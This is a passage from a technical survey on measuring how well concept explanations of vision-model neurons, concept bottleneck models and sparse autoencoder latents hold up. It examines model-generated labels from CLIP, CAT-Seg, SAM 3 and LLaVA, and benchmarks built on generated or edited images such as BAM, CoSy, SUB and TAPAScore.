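SigLIP works similarly but also converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. These labels take very little compute, because the model processes each image only once. The score doesn't show where in the image the concept is. Computing IoU also requires a cut-off for the score, and a cut-off that suits "dog" may be wrong for "shiny".

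Label-Free CBM learns its concepts from CLIP's scores. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) acknowledges that this works best on the kinds of images CLIP handles well. For specialised fields such as medicine, it recommends methods that use human labels when available.

Segmenters and detectors also locate the concept. CAT-Seg, an open-vocabulary segmenter, takes an image and a list of words and assigns each pixel one word from the list. Grounding DINO, a detector, takes an image and a phrase and draws boxes around whatever matches the phrase. VLG-CBM, a concept bottleneck model, learns from these boxes and uses them to discard doubtful detections. It can also train on the cut-out regions, so that its concepts depend less on the background.

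Multimodal language models can answer questions about an image. A researcher can ask LLaVA, an open model, whether a photograph shows a necktie and record its yes-or-no answer. The researcher can also draw a box around a region and have the model choose a name for it.

These models differ in what they produce when the concept is absent:

| Model | Input | Output | Output when nothing matches |
|---|---|---|---|
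| CLIP, SigLIP | image and phrase | one score | a score, ideally a low one |
| CAT-Seg | image and list of words | one word per pixel | a word from the list anyway |
| Grounding DINO, SAM 3 | image and phrase | boxes or masks | ideally none |
| LLaVA | image and question | yes, no or a name | "no", if the question allows it |

### From a word list to a formula

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* uses CAT-Seg's masks to describe neurons with formulas like "(cat AND white) OR dog". The method has four steps:

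1. The user writes a list of concepts and divides it into subsets, such as bird species, body parts and coloured body parts.
2. CAT-Seg labels every pixel of the probing dataset once for each subset.
3. A clustering algorithm divides each neuron's activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest.
4. For each range, a search finds the formula whose masks best overlap the active pixels. It starts with the five best single concepts, extends them with AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the five best results, and stops at three concepts.

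A pixel gets only one word from each subset, so "cat AND white" can match a pixel only if the two words are in different subsets. Earlier versions of the method used masks drawn by people, which limited them to the few datasets that have such masks.

The study compared the two kinds of mask by using photographs from ADE20K to explain 512 neurons of a scene classifier. The concept names were the same for both kinds of mask.

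| Activation range | IoU, human masks | IoU, CAT-Seg masks | Concepts shared by the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The study concludes that replacing human masks with CAT-Seg's doesn't noticeably reduce the quality of the explanations. The IoU scores are weak evidence for this, because each version is scored against its own masks. An IoU of 0.079 measures how well the formula fits CAT-Seg's masks, which may be wrong. A more direct test would score the formulas found with CAT-Seg's masks against the human masks.

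A second experiment, with 50 neurons and photographs from Pascal VOC, shows how misleading the comparison can be. In the lowest range, the IoU was 0.077 with human masks and 0.189 with CAT-Seg's, probably because Pascal VOC's annotators outlined only 20 kinds of object, while CAT-Seg had to give every pixel one of the listed names. The extra masks gave the formulas more area to overlap with, whether or not the names were right. In the highest range, the IoU was higher with human masks, at 0.077 compared with 0.051 for CAT-Seg's.

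The shared concepts are more informative. In the highest range, which matters most for naming a neuron, 44% of the concepts differ. Some of these differences are harmless, such as "CD player" in one explanation and "video player" in the other. Others are mistakes, such as vertical tanks that the segmenter often labels as arcade machines. The study attributes 12% of concepts to differences in granularity. Another 17% are pairs that appear together in more than half of the relevant images, and 19% are pairs that rarely or never do. (These add up to slightly more than 44%.)

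The method is most useful where no human masks exist. The study also explained 2,048 neurons of a bird classifier. Using human masks required showing the classifier ADE20K's photographs, which led to explanations like "pool table" (IoU 0.328), even though the classifier's own dataset, CUB, contains no pool tables. A segmenter limited to COCO's categories gave names like "bird" and "animal", which fit nearly every neuron in a bird classifier.

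In a survey, 100 people rated the explanations from 1 to 5. For the bird classifier, they gave the open-vocabulary explanations 4.30 for relevance, compared with 1.51 for ADE20K's and 2.59 for COCO's. But when they rated how well the concepts matched the active regions, the COCO explanations scored highest, at 3.83 against 3.32. The participants saw only active regions, so they couldn't tell whether a name as broad as "bird" also fit inactive ones.

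### How people and models labelled SAM 3's data

CAT-Seg is small by current standards. SAM 3, from November 2025, learned from far more data, most of which models had checked. The labelling process works like this:

1. A model proposes phrases for an image, such as "striped cat". It also proposes phrases that are probably wrong but easy to confuse with the right ones.
2. SAM 3 draws masks for each phrase.
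3. A checker accepts or rejects each mask.
4. A checker decides whether the accepted masks cover everything in the image that fits the phrase.
5. If they don't, a person adds or corrects masks.

At first, people did all the checking. Meta then trained a language model, Llama 3.2, on their answers and used it as an "AI verifier" for steps 3 and 4.

| Phase | Who checked | Pairs of image and phrase |
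|---|---|---|
| 1 | people | 4.3 million |
| 2 | people and AI verifiers | 122.2 million |
| 3 | mostly AI verifiers | 19.5 million |

Meta tested the verifiers on masks that several people had checked, setting one person's answer aside and treating the majority of the others as correct. On whether to accept a mask, people agreed with the majority 75.0% of the time and the verifier 77.7%. On whether anything was missing, people agreed 81.8% of the time and the verifier 81.1%. The verifiers therefore predict other annotators' answers about as well as one trained annotator does. This test can't reveal mistakes that most annotators make, and a model trained on their answers may well have learned those mistakes.

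The verifiers save the most time on absent concepts. For unfamiliar food and drink, a person working alone took 71 seconds on an absent phrase, while the full process needed 6 seconds of human time. For phrases that were present, the time fell only from 236 to 152 seconds, because people still had to correct masks.

The resulting dataset covers 4 million phrases and 5.2 million images, but it leaves blank nearly all of the label table that evaluation needs. The average image has labels for 28 phrases, and the average phrase has labels for about 36 images, of which only about four show the concept. Meta also built a larger set without human checking, with 38 million phrases and 1.4 billion masks. Meta's separate test set has 207,000 phrases and also labels only a few of them for each image.

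Annotators could also reject phrases that don't identify objects, and *SAM 3* gives "blue" as an example. The training data contains phrases like "blue car" but may therefore be of little use to a researcher who wants masks for the colour alone.

### Phrases that people read differently

Some phrases have several reasonable readings. A "mirror", for example, may or may not include its frame. For one part of the test set, Meta had three people independently outline what each phrase refers to, from scratch. Meta then compared SAM 3's answer with all three outlines and counted only the best match.

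Meta measured human agreement in the same generous way, by taking the best-matching pair among the three annotators. The main score is a measure of how well the masks match, multiplied by the correlation between the yes-or-no answers about whether the concept is present. On the images with three annotators, the best pairs scored 76.2 out of 100, while randomly chosen pairs scored 55.5. The correlation for presence alone was 0.99 for the best pairs and 0.87 for the random pairs.

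Best-match scoring is fair to a model that has to guess which interpretation people intended. It is less suitable for testing an explanation, because it scores each image by whichever interpretation favours the explanation. A "large dog" unit could get credit for responding to one labrador by one person's standard and for ignoring another labrador by someone else's.

SAM 3 also has a component for ambiguous phrases. It learns two answers, and each training example updates only the one that is closer to the annotator's masks. The two can then specialise in different readings, and a small classifier chooses between them. The component reduced overlapping masks by 15%. But the output contains only one reading, so a researcher who uses it as a label can't see that people would disagree about the phrase.

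### Errors on attributes and absent concepts

The correlation for presence is the same measure as the correlation between a unit and a concept, applied to two lists of yes-or-no answers. If a unit matched the human answers exactly, its correlation with SAM 3's labels would be the figure in the middle column:

| Phrases in the test | SAM 3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| crowded scenes | 0.90 | 0.94 |
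| food and drink | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| attributes, such as "pink rose" | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| common concepts, such as "Jeep" and "bunk bed" | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The attribute test includes phrases with one word swapped, like "red rose" for a picture of a pink one. SAM 3 is clearly worse than people at these. This matters when evaluating a unit that supposedly detects a colour or a pattern. SAM 3 probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary photographs, because the test includes many phrases that don't match the picture and were chosen because they fooled an earlier version.

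In a series of shorter training runs, adding 30 phrases per image for absent but easily confused concepts raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.68. Using an AI verifier to decide whether the concept is present also raised the finished model's correlation from 0.82 to 0.86.

Masks are harder to get right than yes-or-no answers. *SAM 3* reports the average IoU between the model's masks and human masks on several datasets. A unit that matched the human masks exactly would get the same average score if it were scored against SAM 3's masks.

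| Dataset | Average IoU |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 0.65 |
| ADE20K, 150 concepts | 0.39 |
| ADE20K, 847 concepts | 0.14 |

Scores drop steeply when the vocabulary grows from 150 to 847 concepts. Longer lists contain rarer things and more names that are hard to tell apart, so some of the low scores must come from disagreements about words. A researcher who got an IoU of 0.14 for a rare concept couldn't tell whether the unit or the masks caused the low score.

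### Errors on parts

Explanations often refer to parts of objects, which models name much less reliably than whole objects. In *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026) tested four open multimodal models small enough to run cheaply. Each model had to choose one name from the dataset's list for a region marked with a box taken from human labels. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the human label exactly.

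| Model | Pascal-Part, objects | Pascal-Part, parts | People dataset (LIP), parts | ADE20K, objects | ADE20K, parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 (7 billion parameters) | 62.2% | 15.5% | 14.4% | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 79.2% | 37.7% | 38.4% | 14.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion) | 81.0% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 19.3% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32 billion) | 88.6% | 51.1% | 48.1% | 26.6% | 43.7% |

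The headline range of 62% to 88% for objects applies only to Pascal-Part, which has 20 kinds of object. Even the best model named only about half of the parts correctly. Some of the errors come from small, blurry regions. In a preliminary test with Qwen2.5-VL on 500 images, enlarging each region to 512 by 512 pixels raised the model's accuracy on parts from 44.2% to 51.0%.

The ADE20K figures are low partly because of the procedure. ADE20K's list of about 3,000 names was too long for the prompt, so the models answered with a single word of their own choice. A program then replaced that word with the listed name closest in meaning, or with "unknown" if no name was close enough. For LLaVA, 61% of objects ended up as "unknown". The one-word limit also ruled out answers like "traffic light".

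Larger models would probably do better, since accuracy on parts rose with model size in every dataset. The test is also easier than real labelling in that every box contains something with a correct name, so it doesn't measure how often a model would report a tail that isn't there.

### Model labels compared with human ones

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares three models' labels with existing annotations for the same list of concepts. It uses CUB, Shapes3d (computer-generated pictures of simple objects) and CelebA (celebrity faces). In the table, precision is the share of a model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of true labels the model finds, both averaged over concepts.

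| Model | Shapes3d, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

These models are now several years old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the variation between datasets is still instructive. All three models did worst on Shapes3d, even though its concepts are only things like colours and simple shapes. Debole and colleagues suggest that its pictures look too different from the models' training images. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on x-rays or satellite images, even for concepts as simple as "red".

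Grounding DINO's result on CUB is suspiciously good. Debole and colleagues describe the annotations as expert, but the 112 concepts are those Koh and colleagues kept after their majority vote for each species. If a fifth of the labels are "present", a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90 mean that Grounding DINO agreed with about 97% of the labels. Workers who looked at the photographs agreed with the species labels only 82% of the time, and their disagreements were often due to hidden parts. A detector that relied on the photograph alone should face the same problem. One possible explanation is that the labelling used information about the species, for example by having the detector look only for attributes that the species has.

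Debole and colleagues also trained concept bottleneck models on the labels. On CUB, a model trained on CLIP's scores identified species almost as well as one trained on the human labels, with an F1 of 0.68 against 0.69, but its score for predicting concepts was only 0.25, against 0.91. They call this score an AUC, but several of their models score far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so the numbers may come from a different measure, though the gap is large either way.

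### When one model names the unit and labels the images

The labeling errors described so far mostly make good explanations look bad. They can also make bad explanations look good if the same model writes the explanation and supplies the labels.

Suppose a unit is active on 100 images, 50 of which show a wheel and 50 a manhole cover. No other image in the dataset shows either. A model that can't tell manhole covers from wheels names the unit "wheel" based on the active images, and then also labels the dataset.

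| Source of the "wheel" labels | Images labelled "wheel" | Of these, images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct labels | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| the model that named the unit | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| another model, which labels 50 dinner plates as wheels | 100 | 50 | 0.33 |

Both models make 50 mistakes, but shared mistakes double the score, while unrelated mistakes lower it. The name "wheel" gets a perfect score because it describes what the naming model detects in the images.

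The same model often influences both the explanations and the scores used to test them. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to choose neuron names, so CLIP's scores would be a poor test of those names. De Santis and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to name latents and to label the images for those names. The crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues had a milder version of the problem, since one method used SigLIP to choose its explanations and SigLIP also influenced the human-based scores.

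Searching a long list of names makes the problem worse, because a method that tries thousands of names and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to find names whose labelling errors happen to match the unit. Choosing the name on half of the images and scoring it on the other half removes chance matches. It doesn't remove matches caused by systematic errors, such as labelling manhole covers as wheels, because the model makes the same errors in both halves.

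The network being explained can also share errors with the labelling model, even when the two are different models. If both learned to mistake water for boats, a unit in the network that responds to water may score well as a boat detector.

Different models can also behave alike. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, the segmenters OpenSeed and Mask2Former used the same kind of image-processing network and were both trained on COCO. For the highest activations of the scene classifier, explanations based on their masks had average IoUs of 0.064 and 0.065, compared with 0.075 to 0.082 for the other four segmenters. The paper suggests that OpenSeed and Mask2Former recognise the same regions.

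SAM 3's test data has a related weakness. In its less carefully labelled parts, some of the masks came from SAM 2, an earlier model in the same series, which turned boxes drawn by people into outlines. The part with three annotators is safer because, although they used the first SAM as a drawing tool, they decided for themselves what to outline and didn't see SAM 3's output.

### Checks that can reveal shared errors

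The best check is to have people label some of the images the explanation depends on. In the wheel example, the model's labels are wrong for 50 images. If the dataset has 50,000 images, the labels are 99.9% accurate, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one mistake. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the labels behind a particular explanation are correct.

The mistakes that raise the score are all among the images that activate the unit and carry the label. If people check 40 of those, they will find about 20 manhole covers. Checking them with three raters per image at \$0.004 per rating costs \$0.48. People should also check images that activate the unit but lack the label, where the model may have missed the concept, and labelled images that don't activate the unit. Missed concepts are harder to find among images that don't activate the unit because there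 are so many.

Relabelling the images with a different model takes even less work. In the example, it lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.33. Neither score is right, but a gap this large shows that the score depends on the labels and that someone should look at the images. A small gap is reassuring only if the two models are likely to make different mistakes, so a detector trained on boxes drawn by people is a better check on CLIP than a newer version of CLIP.

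Researchers can also check labels by asking the labelling model about similar concepts. If it labels the same 50 images as both "wheel" and "manhole cover", its wheel labels need checking. The confusable phrases in SAM 3's data are based on the same idea. This check requires no human labels, but it works only if someone thinks of the concept that the model is confusing with the intended one.

To find out how much labelling errors matter in general, researchers need data in which they control the errors. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) provide artificial datasets with adjustable annotation quality for concept bottleneck models. With such data, a researcher can compare labelling errors that are unrelated to the model's errors with labelling errors that coincide with them.

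### Someone still has to choose the list

An open-vocabulary model can look for any phrase, but someone has to supply it. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, one neuron appeared to respond to shop windows. ADE20K's concept list doesn't include shop windows, so the neuron's explanation was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. After a person noticed this and added "shop" and "shop window" to the list, the explanation included the new concepts and the IoU rose.

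The choice can't be avoided by listing every word, because CAT-Seg calculates a score for every concept at every pixel before it picks the highest. With 10,000 words and an image of 512 by 512 pixels, that makes 2.6 billion scores, which take up about 10 gigabytes of memory.

A longer list can also make the labels worse. If "animal" and "cat" are in the same subset, CAT-Seg assigns only one of them to each pixel of a cat, although both are correct. Adding a word can also change the masks for other words in its subset, so researchers have to generate that subset's masks again after every change. If the list has no word for something in the image, though, the segmenter labels it with a wrong word.

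*AnyBottle* (2026) notes that concept bottleneck models trained without human labels still typically use large, fixed lists of concepts. Its method instead starts from a pool of unlabelled concepts, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and repeatedly adds to its list the concept that best accounts for the cases where the bottleneck model still disagrees with an ordinary classifier. This produces a shorter list that suits the task, but the latents on it still need names, and testing those names requires labels again.

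## Testing on generated and edited images whose concepts are known

The approaches so far start with photographs and try to find out which concepts they contain. Researchers can also choose a concept first and then make an image that contains it. If they paste a dog into a photograph of a bamboo forest, or ask an image generator for a picture of a dog, they can label the result "dog" without paying a rater. With the pasted dog, they can also compare a unit's responses to the forest with and without the dog to see what effect the dog has.

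### Pasting objects into scenes

Kim and colleagues used an early version of this idea to test TCAV on pictures with printed captions. Yeh and colleagues explain that varying the noise in the pictures and captions made some models rely on the caption and others on the object. Kim and colleagues determined which one each model relied on by giving it only the object or only the caption.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a larger test called BAM. They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of COCO photographs and pasted them at random positions into ten kinds of scene. They made 1,000 pictures for each combination, or 100,000 in total. They left out scene photographs that already contained one of the ten objects, so for these objects the label "absent" is as reliable as "present". Everything else in the scenes,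 such as the lamps in the bedrooms, is unlabelled.

They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed parts of the pictures:

| Classifier | Whole picture | Object removed | Scene replaced with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| names the object | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| names the scene | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the first classifier depends on the objects and the second doesn't. A method that measures importance should therefore assign more of it to the objects in the first classifier. Yang and Kim tested seven methods, including TCAV, and found that some were more likely than others to assign high importance to unimportant objects. The ranking depended on whether they compared two classifiers, the same region with and without an object, or two pictures that a classifier treats almost identically.

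Yang and Kim also tried to vary the dog's importance gradually by adding dogs to between one and ten of the scene classes. Bamboo forests always had dogs, so a dog was a useful clue to that class only if few other classes had one. Removing the dog lowered the accuracy for bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points when up to six classes had dogs, and by at most 2 points when seven or more did. The effect looks more like a sudden drop than the general decrease they describe.

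BAM provides evidence about what a model uses, which a label table can't provide. Its pictures are crude, though, and so are those of similar tests. Klotz and colleagues describe a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by Thomas Fel and others, which arranges separate objects in a collage and checks whether each kind of object has a latent that responds to it. They argue that such scenes lack the visual richness needed to evaluate larger SAEs.

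### Generating images from an explanation

Image generators can produce more natural pictures, and for far more concepts. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use them to test any explanation that fits in a prompt:

1. An image generator draws pictures of the explanation, such as 50 pictures of a "coffee mug".
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, such as ImageNet's validation set.
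3. A score compares the neuron's activations on the two sets.

The first score is the AUC, here the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more strongly than a control photograph. The second is the mean activation difference (MAD), measured in standard deviations of the control activations. With $a$ for the list of activations on the control photographs and $b$ for the list on the generated pictures, it is

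$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\mu(b) - \mu(a)}{\sigma(a)}$$

Kopf and colleagues first tried this on neurons in the final layers of four ImageNet classifiers, where each neuron stands for a known class. The correct class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and a random name had 0.44 to 0.49. The generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more strongly than photographs of the same class, but the two ranges of activation overlapped widely.

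They then compared three explanation methods on 50 neurons from a late layer of each of six networks. The table shows the average AUC.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161 (scenes) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
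| ResNet-50 (scenes) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has the highest AUC on four networks, but it chooses its explanations by AUC, which may give it an advantage. By MAD, CLIP-Dissect comes first on all four convolutional networks (the ResNets and DenseNet). MILAN's explanations score little better than random names. Some of them, like "white areas" and "similar patterns", are hard for the image generator to depict, which may partly explain the low scores. Kopf and colleagues reply that people should be able to understand an explanation anyway, but people can easily understand "white areas".

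Scores were generally lower for neurons in earlier layers of ResNet-18. These neurons tend to respond to simple patterns, which are hard to describe and to draw.

### Why the score favours narrow names

A prompt provides labels only for the concepts named in it. A picture generated from "dalmatian" probably shows a dalmatian, but we can't tell from the prompt whether it also shows grass or a collar. If the generator nearly always puts dogs on grass, a unit that responds to grass will look like a dalmatian detector.

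The prompt also provides no pictures of related concepts, which makes it hard to tell when a name is too narrow. Take the unit from earlier that responds only to flying birds, which appear in 40 of 1,000 photographs. Suppose that flying birds always activate it more strongly than anything else, that activations are otherwise random, and that generated pictures vary in the same way as the photographs. With the 1,000 photographs as the control set, the scores are:

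| Name | Generated pictures that show a flying bird | AUC | IoU with complete labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| flying bird | 100% | 0.98 | 1 |
| flying gull | 100% | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| bird | 40% | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| sky | 13% | 0.54 | 0.13 |

"Flying gull" ties with the correct name, "flying bird", because every flying gull activates the unit. The sparrows and pigeons that show the name is too narrow are only in the control set, where they make up a few percent of the photographs and barely affect the score. If gulls activated the unit a little more strongly than other birds, MAD would even score "flying gull" above "flying bird".

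The same weakness makes AUC fail the missing labels test when the labels are the ground truth. It also hides a unit's second meaning. A unit that responds to both dogs and cars can get nearly perfect scores for "dog" because nobody generated pictures of cars to test it on.

The control set also biases the scores against broad names. If a tenth of the control photographs show a bird, a perfect bird detector gets an AUC of only 0.95 for "bird", because those photographs activate it as strongly as the generated ones do. A perfect detector of one rare species would get almost 1 for that species.

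Researchers could reduce the problem by also generating images of closely related concepts. If images of flying sparrows activate the unit as strongly as images of flying gulls do, the label "flying gull" is too narrow. But a person or a language model has to think of the right related concepts to test.

### Birds with the wrong colours

Generated images can also separate concepts that nearly always occur together. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) that reports a blue crown for every photograph of a blue jay may be detecting the crown or inferring it from the species. There are no photographs of a blue jay with a yellow crown, but a generated image of one would show which the model is doing.

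Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, generated images of such birds. Given a prompt for a blue jay with a yellow crown, the image generator FLUX tends to produce an ordinary blue jay, so they had it generate two images at once, one from that prompt and the other from a prompt for any bird with a yellow crown, which is much easier to generate.

FLUX starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. Both pictures start from the same noise. Let $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon'_i$ be the noise that FLUX wants to remove from position $i$ of the blue jay picture and the other picture. For the blue jay, it actually removes

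$$\bar{\epsilon}_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}(\epsilon_i + \epsilon'_i) & \text{if } |\epsilon_i - \epsilon'_i| \text{ is among the smallest share } \eta \\ \epsilon_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The share $\eta$ starts at 1, which ties the two pictures together completely, and falls to 0 so that FLUX can finish the blue jay independently. Bader and colleagues then discard the second picture.

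The finished benchmark has 38,400 pictures, with 50 for each of 768 combinations of a species and an unusual attribute. Volunteers who had to pick the attribute from a list chose the intended one 94.0% of the time.

Bader and colleagues tested several CBMs, and Alshami and colleagues repeated the test with six models in *CBM-Bench* (2026). The original results give the share of pictures in which a model detects the inserted attribute and the share in which it correctly doesn't report the removed one. The table subtracts the second figure from 100% to show how often a model wrongly reports the removed attribute, so a perfect model would score 100% for inserted attributes and 0% for removed ones. A concept embedding model (CEM) is a CBM that represents each concept with several numbers.

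| Model | Reports the inserted attribute | Reports the removed attribute |
|---|---|---|
| CBM trained on species labels (Bader and colleagues) | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| CBM trained on each photograph's own labels (Bader and colleagues) | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| CEM (Bader and colleagues) | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| people (Bader and colleagues) | 94.0% | 3.2% |
| CBM (Alshami and colleagues) | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| CEM (Alshami and colleagues) | 32.6% | 47.7% |
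| four other models (Alshami and colleagues) | 31–34% | 41–50% |

Every model in both studies detected the inserted attribute less than half the time on average. MCBM, one of the four other models, had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so its average is not very informative.

Chance accuracy of 50% is an odd standard here, because most attributes are absent from most birds and a model that usually answers "no" will usually be right. In Bader and colleagues' study, a CBM with a separate network for each concept had learned to answer "no" almost every time, reporting the inserted attribute in 0.39% of pictures and the removed one in none. Comparing the two rates is more informative, since a model that ignores the attributes should report both about equally often. All six models in the 2026 test reported the removed attribute more often than the inserted one. They seem to predict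 the attributes typical of the species even when the picture contradicts them.

The CEM in the original study is an exception. It predicted the inserted attribute more than three times as often as the removed one. It also predicted only 81% of the species labels in CUB correctly, compared with 96% for the CEM in the 2026 test. The two models differ in other ways too, but the one with higher species accuracy did worse on the unusual birds.

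Training on labels copied across a species rewards this behaviour, because a model that fills in the species' usual attributes always matches the labels. Bader and colleagues compared such labels with workers' original answers for individual photographs. For 17 attributes, when the species label was "present", workers had marked the attribute present in only 57.5% of the photographs. This is close to the 55% implied by the 82% overall agreement that Saralajew and colleagues found.

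But copied labels can't be the whole explanation. A CBM trained on each photograph's own labels predicted the removed attribute less often, but it also detected the inserted one less often. Nearly all real blue jays have blue crowns, so species still predicts crown color however carefully someone labels the photographs.

Vision-language models have a similar problem. Bader and colleagues had CLIP, SigLIP and related models choose one attribute from each group. The models picked the inserted attribute 39–47% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing and 92% for people. They picked the removed attribute 18–27% of the time. If one of these models labelled the images for an evaluation, it could therefore make the same mistakes as the CBM under test.

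### Matching latents to human labels

SUB contains images of birds with unusual attributes, but it doesn't show the same bird before and after a change. Klotz and colleagues created such before-and-after pairs to test SAE latents. They first matched latents to the human labels in CUB and COCO to determine which latents should respond.

The simplest match is the single latent with the highest F1 for an attribute. To find attributes that the SAE has split among several latents, Klotz and colleagues also look for small groups:

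1. Choose the latent that best fits the images with the attribute.
2. Set aside the images with the attribute that this latent already covers, and choose the latent that best fits the rest.
3. Count the group as active whenever any of its latents is active.
4. Stop when another latent would no longer raise the group's F1, or when the group has three latents.

Suppose 100 images have an attribute. One latent is active on 50 of them and on 10 images without it, for an F1 of 0.63. A second latent is active on 40 of the remaining 50 and on 10 other images without the attribute. If either latent being active counts as a detection, the pair has an F1 of 0.86.

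To choose each latent, Klotz and colleagues recommend a variant of F1:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

$P$ is the share of images activating the latent that have the attribute, and $R$ is the share of images with the attribute that activate the latent. They call these precision and recall, the reverse of the convention used above. The formula gives more weight to $P$ because a latent that covers only part of an attribute is still useful if other latents cover the rest.

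The groups matched the labels better than single latents did for every type of SAE. But combining latents this way only works for some kinds of splitting. It can rebuild "dog" from latents for different breeds. But if one latent is for stripes and another is for bellies, grouping them doesn't rebuild "striped belly", which Klotz and colleagues use to motivate the method, because the group would also be active on striped shirts and plain bellies, not only where both latents are active.

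Larger SAEs have more latents, so more good matches occur by chance. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE, whose weights are random.

### Changing one thing at a time

Klotz and colleagues found a latent that matched "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most were all tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball.

To expose such latents, they used the image editor FLUX.2 to make two sets of image pairs:

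- **synCUB** has 2,933 pairs in which one attribute of a bird changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted. The editor receives the original photograph and a second photograph that shows the new attribute.
- **synCOCO** has 2,534 pairs in which all objects of one kind disappear from a scene. It has no added objects, because a car inserted where a table used to be would look unrealistic.

Each pair gives a score based on whether the matched group of latents is active before and after the edit. Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the share of pairs in which the group for the added attribute is active after the edit, minus the share in which it was active before. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same difference for the removed attribute. The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, is

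$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose 100 edits turn plain breasts into striped ones. The "striped" latents are active on 10 photographs before the edit and 60 after, and the "plain" latents on 70 before and 40 after. The score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. The maximum score is 2 for synCUB and 1 for synCOCO, where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to 0.

Klotz and colleagues also checked the groups of latents for attributes that the edit should have left unchanged. On average, each of these groups switched on or off in 21% of cases in synCUB and 12% in synCOCO, which they consider low. But CUB has 312 attributes, so if the average covers all of them, a single edit would switch the groups for about 65 unrelated attributes. The score doesn't show whether the latents are unselective or the editor changed more than the intended attribute. A useful control would be to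 have the editor redraw each photograph without changing anything.

### Untrained SAEs and larger dictionaries

An untrained SAE has learned nothing about birds or tennis, so a score for interpretability should be much lower for it than for a trained one. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations, using their own two scores and three existing ones:

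| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| matching score | agreement between latents and human labels | clearly lower for untrained and random |
| TAPAScore | response to edits | near zero for untrained and random |
| MonoSemanticity score (MS) | how similar the images that activate a latent are | changes little |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) | how well latents predict attributes | changes little on CUB but does drop on COCO |
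| CKNNA | whether images that are close together in the model stay close in the SAE | higher for untrained than for trained SAEs |

The CKNNA result makes sense because even random weights can roughly preserve which images are close together, so CKNNA is a poor guide to whether latents have a meaning. The comparison is less fair to MS and FMS because Klotz and colleagues averaged them over all latents, and they acknowledge that these scores were not designed to evaluate a whole SAE.

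They then varied the dictionary size (the number of latents) from 128 to 4,096. With a TopK SAE, a common type, trained on CLIP's vectors for the bird photographs, the match with human labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the match improved with size for all four types of SAE. For two types, the response to edits improved up to about 512 to 1,024 latents and then declined, and for a third it declined only at 4,096. For the fourth, the Matryoshka SAE, the response improved up to 2,048 latents, but its scores were lower overall.

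The tennis latent, from a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents, suggests one way this can happen. A latent for tennis scenes can match the "sports ball" labels quite well, but it stays active when the editor removes the ball. A larger dictionary has more room for such latents.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, which is reasonable for their SAEs, but the best size may differ for others. With the vision model DINOv2 in place of CLIP, the decline was much weaker, and on the bird photographs the Matryoshka SAE responded best to edits at the largest sizes. CUB has only 11,788 photographs, fewer than three for each of 4,096 latents. For two types of SAE, larger dictionaries reconstructed unseen bird photographs less accurately, a sign of overfitting. Overfitting is less likely to explain the decline on COCO, where reconstruction kept improving.

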